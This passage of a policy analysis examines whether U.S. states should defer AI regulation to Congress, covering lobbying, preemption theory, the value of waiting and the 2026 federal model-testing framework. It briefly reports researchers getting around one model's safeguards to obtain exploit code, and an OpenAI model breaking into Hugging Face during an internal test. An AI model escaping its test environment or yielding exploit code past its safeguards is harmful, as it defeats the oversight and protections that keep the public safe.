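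The simplest explanation for a neutral position is indifference, since a company may have a lobbyist follow a bill that barely affects it. Hall and colleagues suggest that a group may also register as neutral because it prefers to negotiate the bill's wording in private or wants to hide its real view.

Neutrality as a negotiating position fits what Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* calls "constructive lobbying", in which a lobbyist who dislikes a bill offers information or money to help it pass in a different form. This gives legislators who might otherwise distrust the lobbyist's information some reason to believe it. Anthropic did something similar on SB 1047, winning amendments and then leaning in favor of the bill, although it never declared itself neutral.

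Reluctance to oppose a bill in public is harder to document. One account comes from a reader who had lobbied for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images, including AI fakes, without consent. In a comment on a 2026 essay, *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork*, the reader wrote that advocates of a moratorium on state AI laws never opposed the act but would not take a position on it or help behind the scenes. This is one person's recollection, and that person disagreed with the advocates.

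Comparing a bill's drafts is the best way to tell whether a company's neutrality reflects a bargain, indifference or a hidden view. If the sponsor removed a provision the company disliked and the company then became neutral, the two probably made a deal. If the text never changed, the company may have been indifferent or hiding its view, and readers can't tell which from the record.

Datasets also lose detail about company positions. CHORUS counts "support with amendments" as plain support. If it treats opposition the same way, it would score Google and IBM the same on SB 1047, although Google offered to drop its opposition if the legislature amended the bill and IBM opposed it outright.

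### Whether lobbying decides a bill's fate

*Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) examines the positions that organizations reported on bills in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin. Lobbying predicted a bill's outcome, especially when it opposed the bill. It strongly predicted which bills got onto the agenda, but it did not seem to win committee members' votes.

That matches how AI bills died in Virginia and Florida, where a committee chair and a speaker controlled what came to a vote. But it is weak evidence that companies killed those bills. Suppose legislators dislike strict bills and kill eight out of ten of them, but only two out of ten mild ones, whatever lobbyists tell them. If companies oppose all the strict bills and none of the mild ones, 80 percent of the bills they oppose will die, compared with 20 percent of the rest, even though their opposition had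 no effect.

The record of company positions can also understate influence. A company that persuades a chair not to schedule a bill may never have to register a position on it, and one that gets the amendments it wants may end up neutral on a bill that passes. Most organizations take no position on most bills, and their silence can have many explanations.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can randomly choose which legislators a lobbyist contacts. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments with three real lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no effect. The earlier experiments they review had mixed results. In one, lobbying legislators' staff over dinner changed the legislators' positions, but lobbying the staff in the capitol building did not.

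These experiments tested whether a lobbyist's expertise changes legislators' minds, not whether an industry can keep a bill off the agenda or whether a governor worries about companies leaving the state. The null results don't contradict Butler and Miller, but they are a good reason not to assume that a well-argued letter, such as OpenAI's on SB 1047, changed anyone's decision.

### Why an industry turns to Washington

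Companies usually resist regulation, but in 1985 the legal scholars Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued that inconsistent state laws could lead an industry to lobby for a uniform federal law. Their examples were carmakers and the soft coal industry, which faced increasingly strict state rules on air pollution. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, call this argument defensive preemption theory and apply it to climate change.

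In this theory, an industry prefers no rules at all and fights the first state to act. When several more states are about to act, each with its own requirements, the industry decides that one federal rule would cost less than many state rules, provided the federal rule is a ceiling. DeShazo and Freeman add that state laws also leave environmentalists unsatisfied, so both sides go to Congress at about the same time, a point they call the "regulatory sweet spot".

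Fu and Phillips-Robins reach a similar view from their history of preemption. They think Congress is most likely to act after conflicting state laws start to multiply but before states are too committed to them, and only if the industry fears many state rules more than one federal rule.

The theory predicts what companies will ask for but not what Congress will do. DeShazo and Freeman expected a national climate law to include a cap-and-trade system, which limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits. The House passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never did.

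Johnston (2014) offers a rival explanation in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, arguing that federal air pollution rules served the older, heavily developed states. Those states were already moving toward regulation, and a national minimum imposed costs on the less developed states that competed with them. On this account, federal law came more from competition between states than from an industry trying to escape state regulation.

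### What companies asked of Congress

If the defensive preemption theory is right, companies that say "leave it to Congress" should also support an actual federal rule, and that rule should be a ceiling that states cannot exceed.

| Who and when | Federal measure they backed | Would it bind them? | Floor or ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers, 1960s | National emissions standards | Yes | Ceiling, except in California |
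| Robotaxi and car companies, 2026 | SELF DRIVE Act | Yes | Ceiling |
| Drone industry, 2015 | FAA rules, then in draft | Yes, on safety but not privacy | Wanted operators with FAA approval exempt from the state's trespass rule |
| Internet providers, 2017 | None; they had fought the FCC's rules | No | Neither |
| OpenAI, August 2024 | Three bills on safety testing, research and education | No | Neither |
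| OpenAI, March 2025 | Voluntary model testing | No | Ceiling |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | Mandatory national safety rules | Yes | Unclear |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Its own draft bill | Yes | Ceiling on some subjects |

The car industry fits the theory well in both the 1960s and 2026. Internet providers don't fit it, since they opposed the same rule at the state and federal levels. In 2022 advertisers and technology companies supported a federal privacy law in principle but opposed the main terms of that year's bipartisan bill. According to *The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork*, advertisers disliked its limits on collecting data, and technology companies disliked the right to sue and the exceptions that would have kept some older state laws in force.

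OpenAI changed its position the most, and the order of events partly supports the theory. In August 2024, when no state had a frontier law, the federal bills it named put no safety duties on developers. By March 2025 states were considering 741 AI bills, and OpenAI asked the White House to shield companies from them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's proposed federal framework would be voluntary and set no rules. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Insurance Journal (2025) that companies could get liability protections, including preemption, if they let the U.S. AI Safety Institute review their models. The proposal would have exempted participating companies from state rules without setting federal ones, and the institute overseeing it had just lost many of its staff in mass firings.

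Technology leaders also backed the moratorium the Senate rejected that July, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). After preemption failed again in December, Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* called preemption without a meaningful federal substitute "dead in the water".

California's SB 53 was law by then, and New York and Illinois followed. With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI began lobbying states to pass matching laws that would together form a national standard, an approach Lehane calls "reverse federalism". Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* described the aim as AI safety laws that "the industry can live with".

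In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that each state should require a published safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. He also called many provisions of the Great American AI Act, the draft with the three-year freeze on state laws, "thoughtful and worthy of support". In September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked for mandatory national rules and promised to keep backing state bills until Congress passed them.

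OpenAI's request for binding federal rules followed the state laws, as the theory predicts. But it also followed two failed attempts at preemption and the break-in at Hugging Face, and it came while the company was preparing to go public. Any of these could have changed its position. The theory also leaves out reverse federalism, in which an industry can get similar rules nationwide by spreading a text it likes from state to state, as technology companies did with privacy.

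Companies can mean very different things by "a national standard." *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five developers. Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block the release of a dangerous model. OpenAI wants a stronger federal testing body but does not address whether it could halt a release. Google proposes that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded organization under government supervision. Microsoft's 2023 plan would license models. Meta rejects review before release. When a company asks a legislator to wait for a national standard, the legislator should ask which kind it means.

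Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strict as its own proposal. But in October 2026 Politico published a bill the company had been circulating in Congress that would have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive.

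### Compliance cost or delay

The best argument for a single federal rule is the cost of complying with many state ones. Training a model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs little, so a developer sells much the same product in every state. Fu and Phillips-Robins think this makes model development a better candidate for national rules than most uses of AI. The cost of compliance also depends on the number of standards. Carmakers learned that they could tolerate two, California's and the federal one, but not more.

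Companies also argue that states lack expertise. Only the federal government has access to classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, and few state agencies can hire people able to test a frontier model. Colorado's small budget for enforcing its new AI law partly supports this. But the argument is better suited to justifying federal testing than a federal ceiling on state regulation. A state doesn't need classified information to require a company to publish its safety plan or hire an auditor.

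Critics think delay is itself the industry's goal. In 2025 the industry's allies in Congress proposed banning state AI laws without creating federal rules, which was the main objection in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025). The *Revealed Preference* essay adds that an industry endangered by a patchwork of state laws would accept real federal rules to escape it, and that AI companies mostly have not. It also points out that venture investment in American AI startups reached $211 billion in 2025, up 85 percent. That figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because the state frontier AI laws were not yet in force and investment might have been higher still without the threat of more laws.

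A company may also want regulation for competitive reasons. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argued that large laboratories already do everything OpenAI proposed, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. Large companies here resemble the older states in Johnston's account.

Motives may differ even within one company. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, noted that OpenAI praised state laws while its president helped fund a super PAC that supports a national framework to override them. The president's donations are not company policy, but Stan's explanation that the constant concern is "who holds the pen" applies to both.

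Several kinds of evidence would help to separate a worry about compliance cost from a wish for delay:

- **Reaction to an equally strict federal rule.** A company worried about cost should accept a state's rule as national law, while one that wants delay will find new objections. The internet providers failed this test in 2017.
- **Reaction to lenient state laws.** Center for Progressive Reform's *Cooperative Federalism and Climate Change* observed that people almost always complain of a patchwork when a state is stricter than federal law. Lenient rules that differ also cost money to follow, so a company that objects only to strict ones cares about more than uniformity.
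- **Reaction to copies.** A company worried about cost should accept a second state's copy of a law it already follows, as Tech:NYC did when New York adopted California's text.
- **Itemized costs.** A company could publish what it spent on complying with California's law and how much New York's adds.

A Massachusetts bill would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic supports it, while OpenAI and Google have pushed back, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI had supported yearly audits in Illinois, so it does not object to every outside check. Its reaction to the Massachusetts bill alone may not show whether it objects to the departure from the common text, the cost of three evaluations a year, or the bill's strictness.

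OpenAI's record in California suggests that delaying regulation is not its only aim. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reported that in September the company backed four more bills there, on safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots and screening for biological threats. OpenAI would have little reason to support these bills if it wanted only delay, but it would have a reason if it wanted to write the rules.

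The three current proposals in Congress that would leave stronger state laws in place are a better test of all these companies' positions. Companies that mainly want federal expertise could support such a bill. Those worried about compliance costs would probably also ask for a ceiling on state rules, and in exchange they would have to say which state requirements they would accept as national law.

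## Whether waiting led to better rules

When someone asked a state to leave a new technology to the federal government, the federal rule they had in mind came only for drones, where the FAA already controlled flight and Congress had given it a deadline. The answers to the four questions about deferral in the main cases follow. The wait runs from the state's decision to hold off until the state or the federal government acted, or until December 2026 if neither had.

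| Case | Who asked for the wait | Reason on record | What the federal government did next | What happened meanwhile | Years waited | Did the federal rule come? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant smoking, least professional legislatures, 1975–2000 | Nobody on record | None | Held hearings, passed few laws | Other states passed limits | Varied | No |
| Self-driving cars, from 2013 | NHTSA, for any use beyond testing | Too early to judge safety | Revised its advice, set no driving standard | 22 states passed laws by 2018 | 13 | No |
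| Drones, California SB 142, 2015 | Drone trade group | Veto: liability without a privacy violation | FAA safety rule nine months later | Narrower law on spying that fall | Under 1 | For safety, not privacy |
| Police action against dangerous drones, from 2020 | Nobody; states lacked the power | Federal law | Gave trained officers authority | Unexplained sightings in New Jersey | 5 | Yes |
| Internet privacy, California AB 375, 2017 | Internet providers, state chamber | Vague rules from one state | Left its canceled rules unreplaced | Became a general privacy law | 1 | No |
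| Internet privacy, Maine, 2017 | Nobody on record | None | FCC gave up much of its authority | No rule until 2019 | 2 | No |
| General privacy, the 27 states without a law | Groups such as Citizens Against Government Waste | Congress should lead | Considered three major bills, passed none | 23 states passed laws | 8 | No |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Members of Congress, OpenAI, business groups | Veto: wrong way to choose models | Passed no frontier law | SB 53, a year later | 1 | No |
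| Connecticut SB 2, 2024 | Governor | None in the Colorado press accounts | Passed no law | Disclosure law in 2026 | 2 | No |
| Virginia HB 2094, 2025 | Governor | Burden on business | Passed no law | Safeguards in state agencies only | Not a wait | No |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | NetChoice | Governor: too little specificity | Issued an order against state AI laws | Start moved to January 2027 | Under 1 | No |
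| Colorado AI Act, 2025 | Sponsor, industry, governor, attorney general | Time to repair the law | Joined a suit against it | Narrower replacement | Almost 1 | No |
| Utah HB 286, 2026 | White House | National security | Proposed a national standard | House passed a chatbot bill | Under 1 | No |
| Florida SB 482, 2026 | House speaker | AI is a federal matter | Passed no law | Senate passed it twice | Under 1 | No |
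| Virginia chatbot and insurance bills, 2026 | Committee chair | Broadband money at risk, bills premature | Had withheld no money by mid-June | Bills postponed to 2027 | Under 1 | No |

Most of the waits on AI have lasted two years or less, which is too short to show that Congress will never act. Congress has had longer to act on self-driving cars and privacy, and its record there is no better. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who moved to strip the AI moratorium from the 2025 budget bill, said that Congress "has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology", according to the Cato Institute.

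Some states ended up with a rule that more people could accept. California's 2015 drone law punished spying instead of low flight, Colorado's replacement for its AI act passed almost unanimously, and California's SB 53 followed the advice of an expert panel. All three improvements came from work inside the state and did not depend on a federal rule. Colorado and California also gave up protections, so the new rules were better partly in the sense that they were easier to pass.

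A state can use federal expertise without waiting for a federal law. A 2025 Texas law refers to NIST's existing, voluntary framework for managing AI risk. According to the Cato Institute, a company that discovers its own violation of the law can avoid prosecution if its risk management substantially complies with that framework or a similar recognized standard.

### Weaker legislatures and reluctant governors

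McCann and colleagues found that the least professional legislatures passed fewer restaurant smoking laws after a busy year in Congress, while the most professional passed more. The technology cases only partly fit this pattern.

The clearest cases of states deferring on AI were Utah and Florida, which both have short legislative sessions. But limited legislative capacity doesn't explain Florida's deferral, because the Senate passed the bill and the House speaker stopped it. Utah's House leaders were also responding to direct pressure from the White House, which is different from noticing a hearing in Congress.

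Montana, North Dakota and Texas, whose part-time legislatures meet only in odd-numbered years, all passed AI laws in 2025 without waiting for federal action. Montana's law requires a risk management policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure, and North Dakota's bars people from using an AI-powered robot to stalk or harass someone. These are narrow subjects that a small staff can handle. Waiting also sets these legislatures back further than those that meet every year, because dropping a bill delays it by two years.

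In the states with stronger legislatures, the hesitation mostly came from the governor. Both chambers had passed SB 1047 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and HB 2094 in Virginia before the governor vetoed or rewrote them. The smoking data show only whether a state adopted a law in a given year, so a veto looks the same as a bill that died in committee. A study of AI laws that used the same coding would count California in 2024 as a professional legislature that failed to act. To test the theory, researchers would need to record passage by both chambers separately from the governor's decision.

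McCann and colleagues also cite earlier research on the reverse effect, in which presidential vetoes spurred states to act. Maine responded similarly when it passed an internet privacy law after the FCC had given up its authority.

### What waiting is worth

Waiting has value if the state can learn something in the meantime. Suppose a technology will last ten years, and a rule has an even chance of fitting it. The rule yields 100 a year if it fits and loses 60 a year if it doesn't. After two years, everyone will know whether it fits.

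| Choice | If the rule fits | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a permanent rule now | +1,000 | −600 | 200 |
| Wait two years, then act only if it fits | +800 | 0 | 400 |
| Pass it now, repeal it after two years if it doesn't fit | +1,000 | −120 | 440 |

Waiting is worth twice as much as a permanent rule because the state avoids being stuck with a mistake. A rule that the state can repeal is worth even more, because the state learns the same thing while gaining an average of 20 a year.

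Waiting is worth less if the lesson may never come. Suppose it comes with probability *q*, and that without it the state never acts. Waiting is then worth 400 × *q*, which is more than the permanent rule's 200 only when *q* is above 50 percent. The repealable rule is worth 200 + 240 × *q*, because the state keeps the rule if the lesson never comes. It is worth more than waiting at every value of *q*.

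A bad law can survive because an agency or an industry has grown used to it. If a state is certain to learn whether a rule is bad but might fail to repeal it, waiting is better when the chance of failure is more than one in six. Colorado's experience suggests that legislatures can undo a technology law when enough people dislike it, although Colorado did so before the law took effect. An expiry date would help, since the legislature would then have to vote to keep the rule. Utah and Texas instead set time limits on relief from rules, in programs called regulatory sandboxes. A model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, would ease the rules for a company for a set period and number of users while the state learned which rules it needed.

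Now add a harm that nobody can undo. Say that each year there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster costing 10,000, and that a rule that fits would prevent it. That adds 100 a year on average to a rule that fits:

- The permanent rule is now worth 700, waiting 800 and the repealable rule 940.
- Waiting beats the permanent rule only if the lesson is at least 87.5 percent likely.
- The repealable rule beats waiting unless the chance of failing to repeal a bad one is above 58 percent.

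The reason is the two unprotected years. A legislature can repeal a bad rule in its next session, but it cannot reverse a disaster.

Irreversible harm can also be a reason to oppose a rule. If robotaxis crash much less than human drivers, people die in avoidable crashes while a state keeps robotaxis off the road. The numbers here are invented, and the argument depends on which mistake is harder to undo.

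### Why each state would rather go second

Unlike in the example, some state usually has to try a rule before others can learn from it. In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis praised the federal system because "a single courageous state" could serve as a laboratory for the others. But *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman 1980) points out that politicians who want to be reelected have little reason to take a risk when they can copy a neighbor's success.

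*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) models two states that each choose a policy and decide whether to experiment with it. An experiment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*, and success adds 1 to the policy's value. Each state then sees both results and either keeps its own policy or switches to the other's. A state on its own would experiment whenever *p* is greater than *k*.

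Suppose two states want the same policy, each experiment has a *p* = 0.5 chance of success and costs *k* = 0.3, and a success is worth 1 to each state. If only one state experiments, it expects 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, while its neighbor expects 0.5 because it can copy a success without paying for an experiment. If both experiment, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.75, so each expects 0.45. Two experiments are better for the pair (0.9 against 0.7), but the second state does better by watching. If each waits for the other, both get nothing. Cliff Hayes, the Virginia committee chair, made the same point when he said that it was not always best for a state to go first.

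Callander and Harstad also predict that states will choose policies their neighbors find less useful, to discourage copying. The AI laws don't fit that prediction. The Colorado and Connecticut sponsors wrote identical bills, hoping other states would adopt them, and New York's governor copied California. Legislators seem to enjoy being copied, and companies prefer matching laws. Callander and Harstad's basic model leaves out any benefit from matching, though they add one in an extension.

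Their most relevant result is that states can become more willing to experiment when a central government will later impose one policy on everyone, because they compete to have theirs chosen. Stanford GSB (2015), describing the research, gives the example of the Massachusetts health reform, parts of which Congress later adopted. The prospect of a federal law can therefore give states a reason to act early, provided that Congress is likely to copy one of them. Representative Trahan's first AI draft offers that incentive, since her office described it as a way to "federalize" three state laws, but a moratorium with no federal rules does not.

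Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, found that central control produces more innovation when local governments are numerous or much alike, but that decentralized control may do better when there are several new policies to try. The United States has fifty states and many candidate AI policies, so the theory could favor either approach. The legal scholars Wiseman and Owen argue that the idea of states as laboratories is largely a myth, and describe rigorous experiments in farming, education and welfare that federal agencies designed and mostly ran. No state has set up its AI law as an experiment with a comparison group and planned measurement.

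### Waiting on frontier AI

Frontier models change quickly, which limits how long either a rule or a delay is useful. For example, Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* explains that better algorithms erode thresholds based on computing power, and that further training can change what a model does without crossing them. This rapid change is a better argument for rules that the state can update than for waiting, since the technology won't stabilize in two years.

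Few companies develop frontier AI models, and most are in California. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), argue that frontier rules should apply to the few large developers rather than to particular models. A rule for a handful of companies is easier to enforce and to correct. It also lets other states free ride. Once California requires a developer to publish its safety framework, a legislator in Ohio can read it without Ohio passing a law. Most states therefore lose little by waiting for another state to act, as long as one or two large states don't wait.

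The harm, however, crosses state lines. California has about 12 percent of the country's people but most of the leading AI companies. A legislature that considered only its own residents would weigh most of a rule's cost against a small part of its benefit, so it would tend to regulate too little. This supports Lofgren's view that frontier safety is a national matter, but not her advice to wait, because even a weak state rule protects people in other states while Congress does nothing.

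Technical capacity is the states' most serious weakness. No state has a team that can test whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, and none can use classified information to judge the results. States can make up for part of this, as Illinois did by making companies pay for independent auditors. But they can't easily judge whether a particular model is too dangerous to release, and the events of June 2026 suggest that federal officials find this hard too.

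### What fills the gap in 2026

**Federal testing.** The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release for companies that agree to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken part since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that prefers voluntary testing to any new approval power. President Trump expanded the arrangement on June 2, 2026, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order. It gave officials 60 days to do two things:

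- Create a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

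The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Its benchmark concerns cyberattacks only, while California's law also covers biological and other weapons.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records, 60 pages in total, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

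On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, for selected cybersecurity partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, ten days after the order, the government went beyond making requests and used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

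Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. It still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again in late June and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, faster reports of safeguard failures and staff for joint research. It also asked for the rules to be "codified in strong regulation" that applied equally to every developer.

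On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a wide release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the program is voluntary in name only and that Congress never authorized it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the conservative Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same view. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the episode may have had more to do with the administration's long feud with Anthropic than with fear of the model.

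Just Security points out that the June order doesn't rely on any statute that would allow mandatory permits, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose them. But the government already has the power to impose export controls, so a company that defies a request has reason to expect them. The federal government can therefore stop a release, but nobody outside it knows what standard it uses.

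A state legislator who was waiting for a federal rule cannot do much with this. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. California could hardly designate the framework under SB 53's federal-equivalence clause, because a state cannot compare a secret document with its own law. The framework the order describes also concerns access before release, and a 30-day window before release might not have covered the internal test in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

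**Company policies.** Large developers publish safety frameworks and decide for themselves when a model is ready. Anthropic is also drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of safeguard failures. It would score how much a failure helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A shared scale might have shortened the June dispute. These policies are binding only where a state law such as SB 53 requires a company to follow what it has published.

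Under general law, a person injured by an AI model can sue for negligence, but has to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Few outsiders have the documents to prove this. Criminal law covers people who use AI to break into computers, and the June order made those cases a priority. But criminal law is poorly suited to cases where a model breaks in without anyone intending it to.

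| What applied to frontier models in late 2026 | Binding? | Public? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing framework | No | No | Cyberattack abilities only, as far as the order shows |
| Export controls | Yes | No published standard for AI releases | Officials decide case by case |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Cannot stop a release; misses most incidents without injury |
| Company policies | Only through state law | Mostly | Companies write and revise them |
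| Negligence and criminal law | Yes | Yes | Works after the harm |

The term "regulatory vacuum" accurately described frontier AI from Newsom's veto in September 2024 until SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. During those fifteen months, companies tested their models with the government only voluntarily. The term is no longer accurate, but the public rules still leave two important gaps. No published rule lets anyone stop the release of a dangerous model, and a model can escape its test environment without anyone having to report it.

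The word fits the other technologies less well. Self-driving cars have been subject to state permits, federal recalls and crash reporting throughout. People in the 27 states without a general privacy law still have federal protection for certain records, such as credit reports, but not for most of what apps and websites collect about them. Discrimination stayed illegal in Colorado while the AI act was on hold, but nobody was required to check for it.
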